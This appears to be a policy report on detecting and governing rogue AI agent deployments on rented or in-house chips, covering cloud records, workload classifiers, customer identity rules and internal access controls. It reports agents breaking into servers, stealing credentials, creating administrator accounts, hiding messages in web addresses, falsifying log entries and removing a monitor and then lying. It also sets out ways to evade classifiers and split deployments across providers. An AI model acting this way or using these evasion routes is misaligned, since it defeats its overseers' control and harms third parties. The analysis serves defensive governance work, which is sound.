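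Some of the omitted factors reduce the compute a deployment needs. Agents spend part of their time waiting for a website or a program to respond, and the chips can serve other agents while they wait. The chips also don't have to reprocess an agent's whole history at every step if they keep the intermediate results. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for such stored input, which suggests that this saves a lot of compute.

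If the deployment achieved only 4% of peak speed, the chips would serve about 120 agents. Getting an exact number would require testing this model on these chips with a realistic workload, but even 120 agents are more than enough for a fraud operation or a sustained attack on a company.

### Why training thresholds miss it

The comparison with 10²⁶ FLOP overstates what the thresholds cover. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that all three attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The sixteen chips could therefore run a model for 500 years without triggering those duties.

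Lawmakers could set a separate threshold for inference, but one low enough to cover this deployment would also cover any company that keeps two servers of AI chips busy. An operator who needed the agents for only a month would use about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, well below a limit of 10²³. Counting chips instead of operations has the same problem. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from when GPT-4 was new, Heim, a compute-policy researcher, suggested a register of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. That would have been a short list of potential frontier developers, and someone with sixteen chips would fall far below the cutoff.

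An operator can also get more out of a weaker model by using more compute for inference, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times and keeping the best result. Ansari suggests, with illustrative numbers, that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away may take only 10²⁴ in a model given this extra inference compute. A model below the training threshold can therefore do some of what a model above it can do, but the operator can run fewer agents per chip.

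Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter for finding potentially dangerous models. Thresholds can also reduce rogue deployments indirectly if they trigger a duty to protect the parameters from theft. This doesn't help with Mistral Large 4, because its parameters are publicly available.

### What the cloud firm's records contain

If the operator rents the sixteen chips, the compute provider has at least some information about the deployment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers collect. The last column of the table below applies its findings to the Mistral example.

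| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, login addresses | Yes | Much of it | A customer, perhaps under a false name |
| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all | Two servers, about 140,000 chip-hours a year |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by slowing the work down | Busy chips, probably running a model |
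| How hard each chip's cores and memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, by slowing the work down | The same, in more detail |
| Code, data and text | Normally not | No need to | Which model it is, its instructions and its targets |

The provider's most reliable information is its billing records, because it controls the machines and knows how long it rented them out. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented gives an upper limit on the customer's computation, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The sixteen chips, even perfectly used, could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The provider can therefore be certain that the customer hasn't used them to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it can't tell from the records whether the customer is running a rogue agent.

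Cloud firms designed their services so that they would not see the information in the last row of the table. In the interview, Heim gives the example of Netflix, which rents computing from Amazon even though Amazon runs a competing video service. Netflix does so because it trusts that Amazon has no insight into what it runs there. Few companies would put customer data or trade secrets on rented machines if the provider routinely read them.

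Network traffic gives the provider limited extra information. The provider can see which addresses a server connects to and how much data passes, but the content is usually encrypted. At about four bytes per token, even 61,500 tokens per second is only about 250 kilobytes per second, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Downloading the model's trillion parameters is conspicuous, but every legitimate customer of the same model has to download them too.

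Suspicious connections are more likely to show up at the firm that hosts the agent's loop, which is also where the shop owner's complaint would go. The company that rents out the AI chips sees only a customer exchanging modest amounts of encrypted text with one other server. Someone would need both companies' records to link the suspicious connections to the rented chips.

Providers may soon see even less. "Confidential computing" keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, so not even the machine's owner can read it. This protects honest customers and would protect a rogue operator equally well. Heim and colleagues see an opportunity here, because the same technology could let a customer prove something about a workload, such as which model it uses, without revealing the rest. But someone would have to require that proof, since a rogue operator won't volunteer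 it.

### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. Providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider protects models from theft with guards and locks as well as firewalls. This could prevent some rogue deployments from starting. Heim and colleagues think providers' existing measures, combined with good security by the customer, are enough to protect against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against hackers working for a state.

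The record keeper stores information about customers and what they rented. Providers already keep most of this information for billing, and Heim and colleagues consider the role highly feasible. The records can't prevent an incident, but they can link a server to a customer afterwards, so the shop owner's lawyer is asking the cloud firm to preserve them. Without a legal duty, each firm decides how long to keep them.

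A verifier actively checks who the customer is, what kind of work the machines are doing and how much compute it uses. It can also ask customers to declare what they are doing and look for discrepancies. Heim and colleagues think all of this is probably feasible for large customers, but a verifier cannot currently confirm which model a customer runs without looking at the customer's code or data.

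As an enforcer, the provider refuses or withdraws access. Cutting off an account is easy, and providers do it routinely when customers break their rules. Heim and colleagues mention disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm as one example of enforcement. But they also say that a provider can't yet act against a particular model, because it can't see which customers are running it. In practice, the provider depends on victims, model providers or the police to identify the account first.

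These roles were meant for a few very large customers. Heim and colleagues deliberately exclude the vast majority of workloads, partly to protect privacy and keep the burden small. In 2024 they expected frontier training to involve tens of thousands of chips. If providers had to monitor every customer with sixteen chips, they would be monitoring universities, start-ups and hospitals, and the privacy argument that made the original proposal attractive would no longer hold. The paper's definition of a compute provider also excludes companies that only sell access to ready-made models, even though their logs are useful for tracing.

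It does cover AI developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues insist that a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its usage internal. This matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents ran in their developer's own test. But when the provider and the customer are the same company, the company would be verifying itself. It can see all the code and text that a cloud firm can't, but nobody independent checks them.

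### Can a provider tell training from inference?

Most work on recognising workloads has aimed at catching secret training runs, for instance under a future treaty, and it works quite well. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine measurements every recent Nvidia chip already reports, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the customer's code or data.

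Training is recognisable because it involves extra work. Running a model, or inference, takes only a forward pass, in which data goes through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the parameters. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A developer can spread this energy use over time, but can't train the model without it.

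False alarms are still a problem when there are many customers. The classifier mistook 3.06% of other activity for training. A provider that checked 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would wrongly flag about 300 in a single half-minute window. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more training.

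They also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. It still recognised an average of 95.2% of cases when the type of disguise was one it hadn't seen before. The figure fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier did worst when the evader trained only a small add-on to the model, a method called LoRA, and hid short bursts of this training among long stretches of inference.

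All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the measurements. A customer who rents machines has limited control over the measurements, but the owner of a data centre could make the software report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that the classifier hadn't encountered. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's parameters.

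Disguising the training slowed it by 28% to 69%, and the power sensor still caught most attempts. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, at 48% to 88%, but adding a rule specifically for the dip raised this to at least 98%. However, an inspector would need physical access to install the sensor, and the test covered only one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. A model fifty times larger, spread over sixteen chips, might look different.

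*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects numerical precision as a test for telling training from inference, because some developers now train at the low precision once associated with inference. It presents monitoring whether the parameters in memory change as more promising, since parameters must change during training and normally don't during inference. It estimates that this would take up to three years to develop.

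*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their methods converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two. While the agents in the RubyGems case were uploading packages, a sensor in the data centre could have correctly reported that the chips were training a model, because the uploads happened during a training run.

### Can it tell a rogue agent from an ordinary one?

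Knowing that a workload is inference does little to identify a rogue deployment. Two customers might each rent sixteen chips to run Mistral Large 4, one to answer questions from hospital patients and the other to send fraudulent invoices. Both servers load the same parameters and perform the same kinds of multiplication on different text. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether their methods could distinguish such cases, and there is no obvious physical reason why power draw or temperature would differ between them. Timing might offer a hint, since an agent that works through the night looks different from a chatbot whose users are asleep, but many legitimate agents also work through the night.

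More detailed measurements can sometimes reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of experts that a model activated. In principle, a provider could use the same technique on Mistral Large 4. But it would then be reading its customers' text, with the legal and commercial problems this involves, and would lose the main advantage of physical measurements, which is that they leave the content private.

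Workload classification is more promising when somebody already knows what a machine should be doing. If a thief takes over a cloud account that has only hosted websites and starts running a large model on it, the provider can see the change without reading any text. The same applies to a cluster that is reserved for training but mines cryptocurrency at night, like the one in the Chinese case that Fortune reported. Asking customers to declare their workloads, as Heim and colleagues suggest, could extend this approach to rented chips, but it wouldn't catch a rogue operator who truthfully declares "inference".

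There is also little research on operators who disguise inference as another workload, such as video processing. In both sets of experiments, the evader was trying to hide training. It is unclear how much this disguise would slow inference down. For now, a rogue operator has no reason to disguise inference, because running a model is an ordinary use of rented chips.

Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring inference in general. He assessed twenty mechanisms and found that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But he rated them assuming that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skills. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

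### Can agents get chips for themselves?

So far the operator has been a person who rents the chips. An agent without a human accomplice would need to obtain a model's parameters, find machines with enough memory, load the model and keep the machines running. The first step is trivial if the agent switches to an open-weight model. To copy itself, it has to steal its own parameters from its developer.

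The 2026 incidents are evidence for parts of this sequence, since OpenAI's agents found credentials, broke into servers and opened accounts at services that ask few questions. But an agent that controls a server may not be able to run a large model on it, because most servers have no AI chips. The agent in the cryptocurrency case diverted computing power it could already reach, which is easier than acquiring new machines.

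To keep renting sixteen chips, an agent would have to earn or steal nearly $1,000 a day and find a way to pay the provider with it. This assumes a price of $2.50 per chip-hour, which comes to $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. With GLM-5.3-Flash on one server, the agent would need half as much money. A human criminal with a working fraud scheme could afford this. For an agent acting alone, a blocked card could end the deployment within days, unless it had already prepared a replacement.

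Stealing the computing power avoids the bill but makes discovery more likely. Heim argued in the interview that data centres try to keep their servers busy, at perhaps 80% of capacity or more, so a model that spread from server to server would slow down or displace other people's jobs, and those people would complain. He compared it to malware that mines cryptocurrency on home computers, which people noticed because their machines became slow. The malware's creators responded by using only about 20% of each machine's capacity, so this defence has limits. Heim expected each side to keep adapting to the other and thought the data centres could eventually win, but he was speculating about a future model.

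His argument doesn't apply to chips that an agent or its operator has paid for, because such a deployment displaces nobody's work and gives no other customer a reason to complain. The provider sees a paid bill and two busy servers, and can readily check only whether the name on the account is real.

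## Do rules on identifying cloud customers reach rogue agents?

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Researchers and American officials have tried for several years to write similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. These rules are mostly aimed at foreign hackers, Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy, or developers of the very largest models. They are rarely aimed at someone who runs a stolen model on sixteen chips, and almost never at a developer whose own agent escapes from a test.

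### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, identified a gap in American export controls. The controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but the companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and cloud firms had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers identify their largest customers, in roughly these steps.

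1. The provider adds up each customer's computation from the chip-hours on its bills. It pays closer attention once a customer reaches, say, 50% and then 80% of a threshold.
2. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects the company's registration documents, tax number and list of directors. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and records their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
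3. It checks these details against government registers. It also asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, who else will use it.
4. It reports the customer to the government if the customer fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models need.
5. It keeps records of whom it served and refused, and looks out for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check loses access.

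Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the compute used to train a model like GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that scale in 2023. Renting sixteen chips costs about $350,000 a year, so the operator of a rogue deployment that small would take more than 140 years to spend $50 million. They chose a high threshold on purpose, expecting most customers to be either far below it or well above it, so that providers would have to examine very few. Their proposal also excluded inference.

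In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider a rogue agent, a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, for instance to copy itself. They conclude that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This could be a real obstacle for an agent acting alone, which has no company registration or passport. But an agent that rents sixteen chips would be far below the threshold, so nobody would ask it for either document.

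A January 2021 executive order had already told the Commerce Department to write identity rules for cloud customers in general. Egan and Heim also make a suggestion more relevant to rogue agents, which is to combine the two schemes so that every account gets a light check and only the largest customers get the full one.

### Lessons from banking

Most parts of the scheme come from rules against money laundering. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns the companies they deal with, check risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports.

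It also led to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in one day, so some customers split larger sums between accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. A cloud customer could split a project between several providers in the same way. This would make a training run less efficient, since developers want thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Agents are much easier to split up, because each copy of the model needs only one or two servers. An operator could rent two servers from each of ten companies and run about as many agents as on twenty servers in one building.

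Egan and Heim want providers to compare their customer lists to catch structuring. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, could show two companies which customers they share without revealing the others. Antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance. The comparison works only if the customer uses the same name with both companies.

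### A check on every foreign customer

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the American proposal that comes closest to a light check for everyone. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers of their services do the same, and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for whole countries that hackers use heavily.

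The agency was mainly concerned with foreign hackers who rent an American server, use it to steal data, and move to another before investigators catch up, so the proposal covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. That makes it more useful to the shop owner than a rule about AI chips alone, because the requests in her log probably came from an ordinary server. In 2021, commenters told the department that providers had no uniform practice for collecting information from new customers, but normally required an email address and a payment method. If the operator is foreign, the proposal would give the cloud firm a verified name that her lawyer could subpoena. An American operator wouldn't have to prove anything, and neither would a foreign one who convincingly posed as American.

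The duty to report training runs was based on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The identity check was based mainly on the 2021 order. But in June 2026 the chairman of the House committee on China was still promoting a bill that he said would make cloud platforms verify their users, which suggests that no general duty to do so had taken effect by then.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

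The measure that is clearly in force, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, has a much narrower target. It is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies based in China already couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but before the rule they apparently could rent time on them in places like Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

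Suppose a data centre in Norway plans to rent 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a company in Shanghai. A supplier that knows of the plan needs an American licence before it ships the chips. If the chips are already in Norway, the data centre needs a licence before it gives the Shanghai company access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The supplier should also obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the government will presume that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

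The requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, and it is low for a rule about chip exports. But a customer could run about 5,600 to 56,000 agents without reaching it if sixteen chips, about 2% of the threshold, can serve between 120 and 1,200 agents, as estimated for Mistral Large 4.

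The rule also covers only companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) shows that Chinese AI firms are the main target. A fraudster with a company in Canada could rent 10,000 chips in Norway without triggering the requirement. Because the rule works through export licences, it concerns data centres outside the United States.

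Companies can probably also stay under the threshold by splitting their orders. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work as one system, so 700 chips in each of two unconnected data centres would apparently not count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve such customers from the rest. Splitting chips between unconnected sites would hamper a large training run but hardly affect a fleet of agents.

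Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. The agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because nothing is shipped to the user. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing that it didn't already have that power. The agency now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on the earlier advice. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, and the agency could still change it.

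### Bills in Congress

The bill the agency supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published its analysis. A future administration might argue that a rogue agent on rented chips poses such a threat, but a licence requirement would help only if the administration knew which customer was running the agent.

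The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Existing law prevents providers from handing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. One of the bill's sponsors, John Moolenaar, instead described it as requiring providers to verify users' identities. If IANS's description is accurate, the bill wouldn't require providers to report anything. It also wouldn't protect a provider that reported a suspected criminal with no link to an adversary.

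Restrictions on remote access may also become law through the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act's provisions on remote access are meant to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Congress had not yet passed the package. A companion measure on tracking the location of exported chips addresses smuggling, which a customer check can't detect.

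Outside the United States, the EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on those who develop or use AI systems, and a company that only rents out machines does neither. Britain's government warned in 2023 against unnecessary burdens on companies that use AI, though Egan and Heim noted at the time that it was considering whether to measure compute. China's new identity system for agents checks the person who registers an agent, regardless of who rents the chips.

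### How the measures do in the four situations

The table applies each measure to the four situations in which a rogue agent can arise. In situations (b) and (c), the rented server usually runs only the agent's loop.

| Measure | (a) Developer's own cluster | (b) Misconfigured or hijacked customer agent | (c) Malicious customer | (d) Self-run copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's full check (2023 proposal) | Only if extended to in-house compute | No, far below the threshold | No, far below the threshold | No, unless the deployment is enormous |
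| Identity check on foreign server customers (2024 proposal) | No outside customer to check | Gives investigators a verified name | Gives a name, which may be false | Gives a name, but a stolen account or front company can pass |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if Commerce requires a licence | Only if Commerce requires a licence |
| Cloud Security Act (bill) | No | Unlikely | Provider may report customers linked to adversaries | Provider may report customers linked to adversaries |
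| November 2026 rule (in force) | Only developers from listed countries that use chips abroad | Only above about 750 chips, for listed countries | Only above about 750 chips, for listed countries | Only above about 750 chips, for listed countries |
| AI Overwatch Act's remote-access provisions (bill) | Only Chinese developers that use chips abroad | No, unless a Chinese AI firm | No, unless a Chinese AI firm | No, unless a Chinese AI firm |

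The 2024 proposal is the only one that would regularly produce useful information about small customers. In (b) it would mainly save time. If an honest company's agent floods a website, the cloud firm could reach a responsible person the same day instead of writing to an email address that nobody reads. In the flour case, the wholesaler wasn't hiding, and a verified name wouldn't have stopped its agent from closing the bakeries' accounts.

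In (c), the check applies to the wrong company, or at least to only one of the two involved. The group that used Claude Code for espionage needed accounts with Anthropic. Rules for compute providers don't generally require a model provider to verify who is paying to use its model, though it can do so voluntarily.

In (d), much depends on how the operator got the machines. If the operator stole a cloud account, the provider has already checked the account's real owner, so an investigator would first reach another victim. The provider could repeat the check when an account's usage suddenly changes, which Egan and Heim's monitoring would detect if it applied to small customers. A front company is harder to deal with because it may have genuine documents and a real director paid to sign. Asking about beneficial owners helps only if the answer is true or the provider can disprove it.

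An agent without a human accomplice would find identity checks harder to pass than a criminal would. It could steal an account, much as OpenAI's agents stole logins, or pay a stranger to open one. But a second check that required a live person would force the agent to recruit someone, who could later tell investigators what happened.

None of this helps much with (a), where there is no unknown customer to identify. Nearly all the edits on the German wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft presumably knew which customer was using those machines. But nobody had to answer the wiki's host. Requiring cloud firms to pass a victim's complaint to the customer, and to confirm that they had done so, might have helped him more than any check at sign-up.

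Egan and Heim raise the possibility that companies using their own chips would also have to keep records. A regulator would learn from these records how much compute OpenAI had used for its tests, but not that 1,200 of its agents were talking to each other.

### Megaspeed and the customer's customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that was one of Nvidia's major customers, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. The important question was who would end up with the chips or use them. Nvidia didn't need an identity check to learn who the buyer was, because Megaspeed was a real company ordering under its own name.

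The government also had trouble answering this question. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reporting by the New York Times. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's legal team contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the newspaper reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. A listing is an administrative decision, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

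The final user's name can get lost when chips are rented through several companies, as in this invented example. A chip maker sells 2,000 chips to a data-centre company. The data-centre company rents half of them to a reseller, which rents them to a new company that a Chinese developer has set up in Dubai. Each seller can truthfully name its own customer, and the Dubai company's paperwork is in order. But nobody has a record of the developer unless someone in the chain asks who owns the Dubai company and gets an honest answer.

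The newer rules do extend to resellers and other intermediaries. The 2024 proposal would make American providers answerable for their foreign resellers' identity checks. The November rule covers access through intermediaries, and also covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the listed countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But both depend on the intermediary's records. A dishonest reseller earns money from the customer it is supposed to report, and can fake records of checks it never made.

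Small deployments are easier still to hide behind an intermediary. A Chinese developer that wants thousands of chips has to find a large data centre, and there are few enough of these for officials to investigate each one, but a developer that needs only sixteen chips could rent them from almost any reseller. The American cloud firm may see a single corporate account with steady usage, while the reseller rents the machines to hundreds of small customers who come and go. A victim who traces an attack to that account would need the reseller's cooperation, possibly in a country where an American subpoena has no force.

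### Objections to checking everyone

A light check for all customers would reach more rogue operators than the present rules do, but it also attracts the strongest objections. Egan and Heim could dismiss most privacy concerns because their scheme uses bills and company documents from a few very large customers and never requires the provider to see code or data. If every individual who rents a server had to show identification, providers would hold passport details for millions of people, including journalists and dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous. The 2021 order calls for limits on third parties' access to the records, which addresses casual sharing but not theft.

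Cost is the next difficulty. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022. Checking cloud customers would surely cost far less, but a small hosting company has no compliance staff to do it. Most of those who commented on the question in 2021 expected substantial costs and wanted the Commerce Department to weigh them. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded by proposing standards that depend on a provider's size and risk, and exemptions for providers with good programmes against abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, and they have a point about resellers, since an exempt company is an obvious place for a criminal to rent from.

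Other commenters thought identity checks were futile because capable hackers know how to avoid them. They are probably right about state-sponsored groups. For everyone else, a false identity costs money, can fail when it is needed, and leaves evidence. These commenters also overlooked honest operators, who caused several of the problems described here and have no reason to lie about their names.

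The government also has to consider that customers may leave for foreign providers. A former congressman makes a similar argument about chip exports in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a law that treated commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He expects the new chip restrictions to help Chinese suppliers in the same way. He doesn't discuss identity checks, which are much less of a burden than a licence, but commenters on the first draft of the 2024 proposal worried that the power to restrict foreign accounts would drive business to providers in other countries.

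Egan and Heim rejected a blanket ban on Chinese access to American cloud services because of this risk. They argued that a provider can see how much compute a cloud customer uses and can cut the customer off, but that the United States loses this control if the customer moves elsewhere. They proposed requiring licences only for companies on the Entity List. The November rule goes further, since it can require a licence to serve any company based in China, listed or not.

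For rogue agents, the more worrying customers are the few who would move to another provider to avoid the check. They need very little compute, so one careless provider in one country would be enough. To address this, Egan and Heim propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. The United States could also threaten to stop supplying chips to countries that refuse to cooperate. Losing that supply would affect a provider's future orders, but the provider could keep renting out the chips it already has.

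## What access limits can a developer set inside its own data centres?

A developer that runs its own model on its own machines is customer, operator and compute provider at once, so customer checks don't apply. Reid and colleagues call this "singular governance". The developer can change any part of the system and refuse to start a job until it knows what the job is for, but no outsider has to agree that its limits are strict enough.

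The law covers some internal use of AI models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies Californian and EU rules on the most capable models, covers models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An agent that escapes from a test seems to fit that description. However, OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and its existence doesn't show that anybody has inspected the company's clusters.

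Developers switch off safeguards to see what a model can do, so they have to rely more on limiting what it can reach in internal tests than in their products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get can cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running without those instructions or that software.

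### Six controls on one job

Most of the useful limits are ordinary access controls, which companies already use for staff and software. These could apply, for example, when a researcher wants to run 500 copies of a new model overnight on programming tasks.

1. The job gets an identity of its own, which no other job shares.
2. Its credentials open the task files and nothing else, and they expire in the morning.
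3. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, gives the job no more than 64 chips.
4. A second person approves the request before the job may load the model.
5. The network refuses every outbound connection that isn't on a short list.
6. A separate system, which the agents can't write to, records what they do.

| Control | What it would prevent | What it costs researchers |
|---|---|---|
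| Separate identity | An agent posing as another job, or a copy running that nobody has registered | Setting up and maintaining identities for thousands of jobs |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | An agent using leftover access for something outside its task | Jobs that fail overnight because a permission was missing or ran out |
| Compute quota | A large unapproved deployment, or cryptocurrency mining on spare chips | Waiting for chips while somebody else's share stands idle |
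| Approval by two people | One insider, or a thief with one stolen account, starting the model | Waiting for a colleague, especially at night |
| No outbound access by default | Agents attacking outsiders, or copying a model to an outside server | No live web pages, and a request for every new package or dataset |
| Records the agent can't alter | Nothing directly, but unauthorised acts become easier to detect | Storage, and less privacy for unfinished work |

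Separate identities would help a developer know which models it is running. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind the attack. Six days later, the company found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic, according to OpenAI's technical report. If a model can't start without a registered identity, the developer can list the running copies at any time.

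Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the strictest policy on credentials, "zero standing privilege", under which the system grants an agent an access right only when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, obtained access tokens in July that were valid for a year. But expiry dates only help while the key that issues the credentials is safe. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found such a key among material that earlier agents had left behind. They could then create new administrator credentials for themselves at any time.

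A quota works best against a single large job. Sixteen chips can run a trillion-parameter model, and nobody would notice them in the overall figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips, where they make up 0.016% of the total. But a job limited to eight chips couldn't take sixteen. The agents on OpenAI's message board pooled the computing power of runs that OpenAI had started itself, so they didn't need extra chips and each could have stayed within its quota.

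Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* summarises an older post in which OpenAI described multi-party approval for access to sensitive resources. A two-person rule is useful only if the approvers really are two people. Responders in July removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and an agent with two such accounts might be able to approve its own request. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would make this much harder. It may be better to approve routine types of job once and examine only the exceptions, such as a test without safeguards, so that approvers don't start granting requests unread. The rule wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had authorised the tests.

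Blocking outbound connections would have helped most in 2026, but it is harder than it sounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but they could get online through a shared internal service. A developer therefore has to block connections from every service an agent can reach, as well as from the agent's own machine. Read-only web access isn't safe either, because a request for a page can carry a message. OpenAI found that agents in training had passed notes to each other by writing them into web addresses. A developer can avoid this problem by giving agents a stored copy of useful pages and packages, which a separate system updates, but the copy is never quite current.

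OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But some of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received contained falsified entries, so an investigator needs to know which set of records a transcript comes from. Agents also interfere with monitoring for other reasons. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes one agent that removed a monitor from a user's code because the example it was following had none, and another that turned off automatic security alerts because of an old instruction not to send messages. Neither agent could have done this if changing the monitoring had required a permission it lacked.

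### How long does it take to copy a model?

A limit on outbound traffic can also slow down theft. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte, about the size of Mistral Large 4, and the developer limits all traffic leaving the cluster to 1 megabyte per second. Copying the model to an outside server then takes

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

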